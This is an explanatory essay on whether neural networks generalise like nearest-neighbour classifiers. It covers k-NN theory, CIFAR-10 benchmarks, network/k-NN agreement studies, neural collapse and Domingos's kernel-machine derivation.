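# Do neural networks generalise like nearest-neighbour classifiers? Training curves and memorisation

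## Nearest-neighbour classifiers, neural networks and the claim that they work alike

A classifier assigns labels to inputs, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. In machine learning, a program derives the classifier from a training set, a collection of inputs whose labels people already know. The nearest-neighbour classifier is probably the simplest method. It stores the whole training set and gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. Neural networks, the method behind most current image and language systems, look very different. Training adjusts a network's many numerical parameters until its outputs agree with the training labels. The network then labels new inputs without using the training set again.

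Many people nevertheless think that neural networks work like nearest-neighbour classifiers, and that a network which labels a new photograph correctly has in effect found a similar one among its training examples. If so, networks should be reliable near their training examples and unreliable elsewhere. But the claim is too vague to test without a definition of "near", because its predictions depend almost entirely on that definition.

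### The nearest-neighbour rule

Lecture notes from Ohio State University trace the nearest-neighbour rule to Fix and Hodges, who proposed it in 1951. The training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each xᵢ is a list of numbers describing an input and yᵢ is its label. Given a new input x and a distance d, the nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) returns the label of the training input xᵢ for which d(x, xᵢ) is smallest. The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) returns the most common label among the k closest training inputs. The usual distances are L1, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and L2, the straight-line distance.

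A post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps stresses that the nearest-neighbour rule has no criterion to optimise and so no training. It suggests that any generalisation comes from the distance measure the analyst supplies.

In a small example, 1-NN has one red training example at the origin of a plane and eight blue ones at (±2, ±1) and (±1, ±2). For any two examples, the line halfway between them separates the points closer to one from the points closer to the other. These lines divide the plane into nine cells, one per training example (a Voronoi diagram), and 1-NN gives every point the colour of the example in its cell. The red cell is an octagon that reaches 1.25 units from the origin along each axis, and everything outside it is blue.

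Under 3-NN the red patch disappears, because a single red example cannot be a majority of three. 3-NN therefore misclassifies the red training example, and its training accuracy drops to eight out of nine. The new prediction corrects an error if the red label was a mistake, but misses a rare case if the label was right. TU Delft's *Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2022), a lecture note adapted from a Stanford course, illustrates the effect with three colours, where stray examples produce small islands under 1-NN that 5-NN smooths over.

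### What it costs to copy one neighbour

Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, given enough data, copying the label of the single nearest example adds only a limited amount of error, even when some of the labels are wrong.

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. A classifier that somehow knew η would always pick the likelier label, and at x it would err with probability r\*(x) = min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. The average of r\* over all inputs is R\*, the lowest error that any classifier can reach. Now let the training set grow without limit. The nearest neighbour of x comes as close to x as one likes, and if η is continuous, the neighbour's label is in effect a second, independent draw with the same probability η(x). The rule errs when the two draws disagree. That happens with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which equals 2r\*(x)(1 − r\*(x)). Averaging over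 inputs gives the limiting error R of 1-NN:

R = 2R\*(1 − R\*) − 2Var(r\*), and therefore R\* ≤ R ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*).

So the error is at most twice the lowest possible one. Suppose R\* is 10%. If every input has the same 10% chance of carrying the less likely label, the variance is zero and 1-NN errs on 18% of new inputs. If four-fifths of the inputs have certain labels and the rest are labelled by coin toss, R\* is again 10%, but 1-NN also errs on just 10%, because no classifier can beat chance on the coin tosses. Larger values of k help in the limit. With the noise spread evenly, 3-NN errs on about 12.2% of new inputs, compared with 18% for 1-NN.

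*On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that hold for every distribution, so continuity is not needed. The assumption of unlimited data is harder to drop. For a finite training set, *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2024) bounds the average error by 2R\* plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as the data grow. The theorem is reassuring only where that remainder is small, and it is not small for photographs compared pixel by pixel.

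### How a network learns, and how to read its training curve

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds adjustable offsets, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list on. The list that a layer computes from an input is that layer's representation of the input. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the first list has 3,072 entries, and with ten classes the last list has ten, one score per class. One can turn scores s₁, …, s_q into probabilities by giving class j the share exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ), as described in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University.

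Training needs a measure of how badly the network is doing. This is the loss, which Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, define as an average over the training examples. A common choice charges each example −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, in which direction a small change would raise the loss, and moves the parameter a little the other way:

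θ ← θ − α∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and α for the step size. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples. With batches of 128, one pass through 50,000 photographs takes 391 steps, and training runs through many such passes, or epochs.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the network labels correctly. The loss also depends on confidence: for each example it is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. With two classes, a network that gives the right label a probability of 0.6 is correct and has a loss of 0.51. If the probability rises to 0.99, the label is still correct and the loss falls to 0.01. Training loss can therefore keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, because −log p reaches zero only at complete certainty and gradient descent can still reduce it.

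Accuracy and loss on the training set don't measure how well the network does on new inputs. To measure that, one keeps some labelled examples out of training and computes validation accuracy and validation loss on them. A training curve plots any of these quantities against training time. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, report a typical case. They trained a network with six convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole picture) for ten epochs. Validation accuracy reached about 74.8%, but validation loss started to rise after the middle of training while training loss kept falling. A few confident mistakes can cause such a rise. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, about as much as the total for 66 images whose correct labels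 get 0.9.

### The contrast on which the argument rests

The same curve for 1-NN is flat. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so training accuracy is 100% as soon as the data are stored, unless identical inputs carry different labels. Li and colleagues warn students against choosing k by training accuracy for this reason, as k = 1 will always look perfect. Validation accuracy also reaches its final value once the data are stored, because if the distance was chosen before training, nothing in 1-NN changes after that.

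A network starts near chance accuracy on the training set and approaches 100% over many steps, though it may never get there. If it does, it can keep changing, and 1-NN with a fixed distance cannot reproduce any later change in the network's predictions on held-out inputs.

However, a training curve alone cannot rule out that the network follows its nearest neighbours under a learned distance, one computed on representations shaped by training. Those representations change as the parameters change, so the training example closest to a given photograph can be a dog at one step and a frog a thousand steps later, even if training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

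Neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers can both fit the training set without generalising alike. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains why in his notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024). Suppose the task is to predict a number, and each training value is the true value plus random noise of variance σ². A predictor that reproduces every training value also reproduces its noise. When it predicts a fresh measurement at one of the same inputs, its expected squared error is 2σ², with σ² from the old noise and σ² from the new. This holds for every predictor that fits the data exactly, including 1-NN. At inputs outside the training set, these predictors differ, and some are clearly more accurate than others.

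### Pixel distance on CIFAR-10

The two methods differ clearly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and horse. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. According to TU Delft, 1-NN on raw pixels labels 38.6% of the test images correctly with the L1 distance and 35.4% with L2, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy is highest at moderate values of k, around k = 7.

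Networks trained on only the same 50,000 photographs do far better. *CoSwin* (2025) compares several, with accuracies from 90.3% for ResNet18, an older convolutional design, to 96.6% for the paper's own model. Networks first trained on a larger collection of other pictures can do better still. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) reports between 98.7% and 99.1%, depending on which component the researchers fine-tuned. Comparing these last results with 1-NN is unfair, because 1-NN had no extra pictures.

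| Method | Pictures used | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 10% | |
| 1-NN, L2 pixel distance | CIFAR-10 only | 35.4% | TU Delft |
| 1-NN, L1 pixel distance | CIFAR-10 only | 38.6% | TU Delft |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 only | 94.6% | *CoSwin* |
| CoSwin | CIFAR-10 only | 96.6% | *CoSwin* |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-10 and others | 98.7–99.1% | *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* |

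Opening this gap takes little computing. The training method in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) achieves the result in its title, and *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that by 2026 the record for the same accuracy on the same kind of chip had fallen to 1.83 seconds.

Pixel distance is mostly at fault, because it responds to backgrounds and overall colour. In one of TU Delft's examples, the closest training image to a horse's head is of a red car, apparently because both pictures contain a lot of black. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance, though a person would hardly notice the shift.

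The same rule can do very well with a better distance. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify than photographs, 1-NN has an error rate of 3.09% with the L2 pixel distance and under 1% with a distance that compares shapes, according to slides from Columbia University. The networks in *CoSwin* have error rates between 0.4% and 0.8% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. A good distance therefore closes most of the gap on digits, so a comparison between networks and nearest neighbours needs to consider more than raw pixel distances.

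### Three versions of the claim

The claim that the two work alike has to be about behaviour, because their computations are plainly different. 1-NN does no work in training and must then compare each new input with every stored example, whereas a network takes a lot of computation to train and little to use, and it does not keep the training images. The claim is that the network gives the answers that some comparison with the training examples would give, and there are three candidates for that comparison.

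**Closeness in the raw input.** In this version of the claim, the network gives a photograph the label of the training photograph closest to it in pixels. CoSwin is right on 96.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images and pixel 1-NN on 38.6%, so the two must disagree on at least 58% of them, which is enough to reject this version for CIFAR-10. Few researchers defend it, and Li and colleagues tell their students that nobody uses k-NN with pixel distance. The idea persists mainly as what people picture when they say that networks only look things up.

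**Closeness in a learned representation.** Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that some layer of the trained network computes from x. In this version of the claim, the network gives x the label of the training example xᵢ whose φ(xᵢ) is closest to φ(x). A horse on a black background can now lie next to other horses. This makes the claim much more plausible but also harder to state precisely, since one has to specify the layer, the distance and the moment in training. Looking up the nearest neighbour may also add little, because φ may already have put every horse in one place and every car in another.

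**A weighted comparison with all stored examples.** Instead of consulting one neighbour, the predictor adds up contributions from the entire training set:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are and aᵢ is the weight of example i. A predictor of this form is a kernel machine. A common kernel is K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²), whose width h sets how fast an example's contribution fades with distance. Return to the one red and eight blue examples, give them equal weights, and ask for the colour of the point (0.5, 0). With h = 0.5 the red example contributes 0.61 and the blue ones 0.003 between them, so the answer is red, as under 1-NN. With h = 2 the totals are 0.97 for red and 4.23 for blue. The closest example loses to the crowd. A kernel machine can thus imitate 1-NN, but it can also behave quite unlike it, and evidence for a weighted comparison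 is not automatically evidence for nearest neighbours.

The MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio is a prominent defender of a claim of this kind. Poggio (2021), in *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, wrote that deep networks "can be regarded as approximating look-up tables", similar to networks built from kernels like the one above. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, extends the idea to transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer's attention step compares one list of numbers, the query, with several others, the keys, and returns a weighted average that favours the most similar keys. When queries and keys all have length one, these weights are exactly those given by the kernel above, scaled to sum to one.

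The mathematics is sound, but the comparisons it describes are not with stored training examples. An attention step compares with keys that come from other parts of the same input, such as earlier words in a sentence, and the rest of each transformer layer compares with centres that training has adjusted. The same reservation applies to an experiment that Poggio cites, in which an image network built entirely from such similarity units reached 75.1% on CIFAR-10, against 75.6% for an ordinary transformer of similar size. This is good evidence that networks can work by computing similarity, but it does not establish that the similarity is to the training set.

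### What people mean by memorisation

Critics often put the claim in other words and say that networks merely memorise. The word has several senses, which do not go together. Li and colleagues use it for plain storage: 1-NN memorises because it keeps all the data and labels. For Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, it means interpolation, that is, fitting the training set: predicting every training label correctly, wrong labels included. A network with enough parameters to do so whatever the labels are is overparameterised, and many networks can fit even labels that researchers have assigned at random. (Interpolation in this sense has nothing to do with filling in values between data points.)

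Infinite Faculty's *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* surveys other uses of the word "memorisation" that the debate about language models has added. A model may reproduce passages of its training text, which is part of what people mean when they repeat Ted Chiang's description of such models as a blurry JPEG of the web. Or it may give the familiar answer to a well-known brainteaser after someone has changed the puzzle so that the answer is no longer correct.

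The strictest sense of memorisation, and the most useful one for comparing networks with nearest neighbours, concerns one training example at a time. A classifier has memorised an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. In the plane with nine examples, 1-NN stores and fits all nine but has memorised only the red one in this sense. If any one of the blue examples is removed, its closest remaining neighbour is also blue, so 1-NN still colours that spot correctly. If the red one is removed, 1-NN wrongly colours the origin blue.

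## The view that networks are nearest-neighbour classifiers in a learned representation

According to this view, the network learns during training to place photographs so that the distances between them are a good basis for classification. It then labels a new photograph according to the training examples nearest to it.

### Agreement between a network and its neighbours

The most direct evidence comes from *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018). They trained a Wide-ResNet (a deep convolutional network), LeNet (a much smaller convolutional network) and a plain network with one hidden layer of 640 units on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. At many points in training, they ran k-NN with k = 30 on the representation that enters the network's last layer and compared its predictions with the network's own.

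In all nine combinations, k-NN was about as accurate as the network on test images. The two gave the same label to a larger share of test images as training progressed, and this share was higher for deeper networks. For the Wide-ResNet it approached 100% on every dataset. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a network learns a new distance and that its predictions are "based on a k-NN search" under that distance.

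Part of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. If two classifiers are each right on 96% of the test images, they can disagree on at most 8%. On MNIST, where both are right more than 99% of the time, they can disagree on less than 2%. Accuracy doesn't fully explain agreement close to 100%, which also requires k-NN to repeat most of the network's mistakes. CIFAR-100 is the most informative of the three datasets because the networks make the most mistakes there.

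Two classifiers can also give the same label with different confidence. To capture this, Cohen and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that k-NN gives to class i and qᵢ is the network's probability for the same class. For k-NN, the natural probability is the share of the 30 neighbours that carry the label. Suppose 27 neighbours are cats and three are dogs. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the divergence is zero. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both classifiers still answer "cat", but the divergence is 0.23.

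With correct labels, the divergence followed the same trend on training and test images throughout training. With random labels, the trends matched only until the network had fitted the training set. The divergence then fell towards zero on the training images and rose to a steady level on the test images. The researchers also produced this split with correct labels by making the Wide-ResNet overfit, that is, learn details of the training set that do not carry over to new images. They trained it on only part of the data, without augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On CIFAR-100, the split came slightly before the network had fitted the training set, when training accuracy was 90%.

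Cohen and colleagues therefore treat similarity to k-NN on new data as a sign that a network generalises. That seems reasonable, but it narrows the view considerably, since the view no longer covers every network that fits its training set. The split in the divergence curves shows that the network's confidence stopped matching its neighbours' votes, but not how often the labels differed. If all 30 neighbours are cats and the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.5, the divergence is 0.69, although both may well answer "cat".

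### Neighbours at earlier layers

A network and a nearest-neighbour classifier are most likely to agree when the neighbours are found in the network's last representation. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for neighbours at every layer. For each new input, they count the neighbours across all layers whose label differs from the predicted one. The prediction's credibility is the share of labelled held-out examples with a count at least as high, so a prediction that differs from the labels of most neighbours has low credibility.

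Credibility was below 10% on geometrically transformed images and on images from classes absent from the training set, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. Credibility was also low for adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. The lower layers place such an image among training examples of its true class, and some later layer moves it among examples of the wrong class. This is compatible with the nearest-neighbour view, because the neighbours at the last layer may still match the wrong answer, but it rules out the broader claim that the network's answer matches its neighbours' labels at every layer.

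Ordinary images also differ in how many layers they need before k-NN predicts the network's final answer. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) runs k-NN with k = 30 after successive layers and records the layer from which the k-NN prediction matches the network's final answer and continues to match it. Difficult images need more layers to reach that point than easy ones, which need a few. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compares 1-NN with networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and finds that 1-NN best approximates the network's decisions when it uses the last layer.

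Some of this agreement is unavoidable. In the extreme case, the "representation" is simply the class that the network predicts, and the closest training examples to a new photograph are all those given the same prediction. If the network has fitted the training set, and every class occurs in it, those examples have that class as their label, so 1-NN agrees with the network on every input, whatever the network computes inside. The last hidden layer is only one step from this extreme, so high agreement there is much weaker evidence than high agreement near the input would be.

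### Chollet's claim about the space between examples

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, defends a related position that does not depend on counting neighbours. In *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he starts by noting that there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28 by 28 images with 256 shades of grey, and that hardly any of them look like a handwritten digit. Those that do are connected. One can morph any digit into any other through small changes, and every image on the way still looks like handwriting. The digits lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Chollet compares the manifold to a crumpled sheet of paper and the network to a tool that smooths it out.

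On this account, the network handles a new digit by interpolation, meaning that it fills in between training examples. The training examples must therefore cover the manifold densely, especially near the boundaries between classes. Chollet writes that one should never expect a network to do more than "crude interpolation between its training samples". *Fundamentals of machine learning*, on Manning's page for the book's third edition, still states that models can make sense only of inputs "very close" to their training data. Chollet does not think that all generalisation works this way. People also cope with situations unlike any they have met, which he attributes to abstraction and reasoning.

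Chollet's claim is mainly about where a network is reliable. It does not imply that networks are k-NN classifiers. The output of k-NN jumps from one label to another at the edge of a cell, while a network's scores change smoothly.

In a well-known reply, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define "between" geometrically. A new point lies between the training points if it is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training set. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

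In high dimensions, a new point rarely falls inside the hull of the training data. A 1988 theorem shows that, for points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost never falls inside the hull when there are far fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost always does when there are far more. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion. Using a learned representation does not help much. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network computes 512 numbers for each image. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 92% of the CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 21% did, and with 30, practically none did. They conclude that current models extrapolate all the time, and that whether a point lies inside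 the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not refute Chollet's claim. He says explicitly that he does not mean averages in the input space, since the pixel average of two digits is usually not a digit. A point can also be outside the hull and very close to the training data. If 360 training points are spaced one degree apart on a circle of radius 1, their hull is a polygon inside the circle. A new point on the circle halfway between two of them lies outside the hull, but only by 0.00004, and its nearest neighbour is 0.009 away. Nearest-neighbour rules rely on close examples, whether or not the new point is inside the hull. Similarly, *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes its extent as "significant yet limited".

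The reply does show that "between" needs a definition. Chollet's version would need distances along the manifold, which nobody can measure without already having a good model of the manifold. This makes his claim hard to refute, which is a weakness.

### Linear rules agree with the network too

Cohen and colleagues also fitted logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the same representations. Logistic regression computes a score for each class, a weighted sum of the representation's entries plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities. A linear SVM also uses weighted sums, but chooses the boundary with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest training examples. Neither classifier searches for neighbours when it labels a new input. Both matched the network's accuracy and gave the same labels as the network with very high probability,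 as k-NN did.

This undermines inferring a network's mechanism from its agreement with k-NN. If that agreement showed that the network carries out a nearest-neighbour search, agreement with logistic regression would equally show that it carries out logistic regression. The case for logistic regression is better, because the last layer of a network like these has exactly that form. The similarity to linear rules also held in more conditions. It was much the same whether or not the network generalised, though with random labels the SVM and logistic regression sometimes diverged from the network on test images too.

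Even if a network agreed with a nearest-neighbour classifier on every possible input, that would not show that the two compute their answers in the same way. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) proves that a layer of linear units followed by minimum and maximum operations can reproduce a two-class k-NN classifier's answer for every input.

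A small network can give the same answers as 1-NN everywhere without ranking the examples by distance. In a simple case, the plane has one red example at the origin and eight blue ones at (±2, ±1) and (±1, ±2). For each blue example u, one linear unit computes 5 − 2u·x, where u·x is the dot product of u and the input x. This number is the squared distance from x to u minus the squared distance from x to the origin, so it is positive when x is closer to the red example. The network answers red if the smallest of the eight numbers is positive, and blue otherwise. At (0.5, 0) the smallest is 3, so the answer is red, and at (1.5, 0) it is −1, so the answer is blue.

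### Why the rules coincide: neural collapse

There is a good explanation for why such different rules agree. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of convolutional network on seven image datasets, and continued long after training accuracy had practically reached 100%. They describe four changes in the last representation:

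- The training examples of each class move towards their class mean, until almost no variation within a class remains.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
- The network's answer approaches that of a very simple rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean.

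Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. They also compared the nearest-mean rule with the network on test images, and the share on which the two disagreed tended towards zero as training went on.

A made-up example shows the effect, with three classes and each photograph represented by two numbers. Before collapse, the cats are at (0, 2.6), (−0.3, 1.9) and (0.3, 1.5), with mean (0, 2). Two dogs are at (2.03, −2.2) and (2.43, −1.8), and a stray one is at (0.73, 1.0), so the dogs' mean is (1.73, −1). Three frogs are close to (−1.73, −1). A new photograph is at (0.5, 0.8).

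The new photograph's nearest neighbour is the stray dog, 0.30 away, so 1-NN classifies it as a dog. The next two neighbours are cats, so 3-NN classifies it as a cat. The nearest class mean also gives "cat", because the cats' mean is 1.30 away and the dogs' mean is 2.18 away. An SVM that separates the cats from the dogs must keep the stray dog on the dogs' side. Its line runs midway between that dog and the closest cat, which puts the new photograph on the dogs' side, so the SVM classifies it as a dog.

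If each class collapses onto its mean and the new photograph still lands at (0.5, 0.8), all three cats are at (0, 2) and are its three nearest neighbours.

| Rule | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | dog | cat |
| 3-NN | cat | cat |
| Nearest class mean | cat | cat |
| SVM (cats against dogs) | dog | cat |

A linear layer whose weights are the class means also answers "cat", with scores of 1.60 for cat, 0.07 for dog and −1.67 for frog. This is no accident of the numbers. With the common centre at the origin, the squared distance from a point h to a class mean μ is

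‖h − μ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·μ + ‖μ‖².

The first term is the same for every class. After collapse, the last term is too, because the class means have equal lengths. The nearest class mean is therefore the one with the largest h·μ, which is the linear score. If k is no larger than the number of examples in a class, then once collapse is complete the rules agree at every point of the plane except at ties, so testing the network on new inputs cannot show which rule it "really" uses.

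Cohen and colleagues did not measure collapse, but even partial collapse would explain much of the agreement they found with both k-NN and the linear rules.

In practice, networks often stop short of complete collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains how this can happen under the usual training method, which combines the −log p loss with a penalty on the last layer's weights. The network can enlarge its representations and shrink those weights. This lowers the penalty without changing the scores, so the loss can approach zero without collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) finds that the classes keep some spread in its experiments, and attributes this partly to strong augmentation, which adds variation within each class.

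*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not collapse on test images, and describes several settings in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) warns that collapse does not by itself imply a small test error. Collapse therefore explains why the rules agree about any new image, but not why the image's representation is close to the correct class.

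### Inputs and representations that separate the rules

The made-up example suggests that disagreement requires classes with some spread and a new input whose closest examples and class as a whole indicate different answers. Many current image systems provide such cases. Researchers train an encoder, a network whose output is a representation, on large image collections, often without class labels. They then freeze it and classify with either k-NN or a trained linear rule. Since both use the same encoder, any difference between their results comes largely from the rule.

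*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with the encoder DINOv2. It also used three collections of unusual pictures: ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier networks got wrong), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) compared two encoders trained on the same ImageNet pictures. DINOv3 learns mainly to produce matching outputs for different views of one picture, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden patches.

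| Encoder | Test images | k-NN | Linear rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | 83.5% | 86.3% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet-A | 58.8% | 71.3% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet-R | 62.8% | 74.4% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet-Sketch | 61.5% | 59.3% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet | 82.2% | 83.4% | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues |
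| MAE | ImageNet | 31.4% | 60.3% | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues |

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the linear and nearest-neighbour rules have similar accuracy for both DINO encoders. On ImageNet-A, the linear rule is 12.5 percentage points ahead, so the two rules disagree on at least that share of the pictures. The linear rule isn't always more accurate, as the results on sketches show, which is further evidence that the two rules use the same representation differently.

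The MAE result is the strongest evidence against the general claim. An encoder with a linear layer on top is itself a neural network, and it is right almost twice as often as k-NN on the encoder's representation. The linear rule also received an average over the picture's patches that k-NN did not, which probably inflates the gap somewhat, but the gap seems too large for this to explain all of it. To fill in missing patches, an encoder must represent colour, texture and position, and these can dominate the distance between two pictures. A linear rule can give these features little weight, whereas k-NN uses the distance unchanged. Training the whole network on class labels would change the representation and might well close the gap, but the agreement would then depend on the kind of training rather than hold for neural networks in general.

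k-NN can still be accurate. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested it on representations from SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and their captions. It labelled 86.6% of the ImageNet validation images correctly with k = 9 and 83.7% with k = 1. Three networks trained as classifiers scored between 85.6% and 90.1%. These networks differ from SigLIP 2, so the results compare accuracy but cannot show whether any network's predictions match those of k-NN on its own representations.

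### What a learned distance leaves unexplained

There is good evidence for the first half of Cohen and colleagues' conclusion, that a network learns a new distance suited to the data. k-NN on a good network's representation does about as well as the network. It does better than k-NN on raw pixels, and the improvement must come from the representation, since the rule is still a vote among neighbours.

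But the question of generalisation then becomes why the network places a new photograph of a cat near the training cats. Their shared label doesn't explain this, because training produced the neighbourhood. The pixel version of the claim could predict before training which photographs the network would misclassify, while the learned version can do so only after training. The learned version is still testable, but it describes a trained network more than it explains one.

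The two methods also handle new classes differently. Geirhos and colleagues added labelled pictures from 64 new classes to their k-NN classifier's stored examples. Without further training of the encoder, the classifier correctly labelled about 87% of new pictures from those classes, and its accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. An ordinary classifier network cannot use such pictures until someone adds outputs to its last layer and retrains it.

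## The view that gradient descent produces a comparison with stored examples

Agreement between a trained network and its nearest neighbours is evidence about the result of training, but another argument starts from the training procedure. Gradient descent changes the parameters only in response to the training examples, so training's contribution to a prediction must come from those examples, and one can try to split it into one part per example. Domingos (2020) worked out this split in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* and concluded that the network is approximately a kernel machine, which predicts by a weighted comparison with all the training examples.

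### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

Let f(x) be one output of the network, such as the score for "cat", and let θ stand for all the parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast this output changes when one nudges each parameter. Domingos's derivation assumes that the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small. The parameters then follow a smooth path, the gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

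The loss L is a sum over the training examples, and example i enters it only through the network's output f(xᵢ). Let rᵢ(t) be the rate at which example i's loss would fall if that output rose a little at time t. For the squared loss ½(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², rᵢ is just the remaining error, yᵢ − f(xᵢ). The chain rule turns the gradient flow into

dθ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ).

Each example thus pushes the parameters in the direction that corrects its own output, and pushes harder the larger its remaining error. These pushes also change the output for a new input x. By the chain rule again,

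df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ), with Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

Kₜ is the tangent kernel. It is large when the parameters that affect the output for xᵢ affect the output for x in the same way, so that a correction at xᵢ carries over to x. If it is zero, training on xᵢ does nothing to the prediction for x at that moment, and if it is negative, a rise in one output lowers the other. Adding up the changes from the start of training to time T gives

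f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ rᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the network before training. To obtain the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, the tangent kernel added up along the training path. He then multiplies and divides each term by it:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ = ∫₀ᵀ rᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / K(x, xᵢ).

The coefficient aᵢ is an average of example i's remaining error over training, with more weight on the moments when the example was similar to x.

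Real training takes finite steps on random batches, but the result mostly still holds. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) proves a version for finite steps, with an error of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to random batches and to common refinements of gradient descent, including momentum and Adam. These change how much each example counts at each moment, but the network's output, averaged over the random choice of batches, is still approximately a sum over the training examples. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives the next corrections. One is also a sum over the training examples, weighted by the curvature of the loss. Another comes from the randomness of the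 batches and does not have that form. Both 2026 papers assume smooth activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions that the layers apply), which excludes the popular ReLU (max(x, 0)).

### Domingos's conclusion that networks memorise

An ordinary kernel machine stores training examples and compares each new input with them. Domingos describes deep networks as equivalent to this method, which "simply memorizes the data" and predicts by similarity. In his account, the network's parameters are a superposition, or sum, of the training examples rather than a list of them, so a single pass through the network compares the new input with every example at once.

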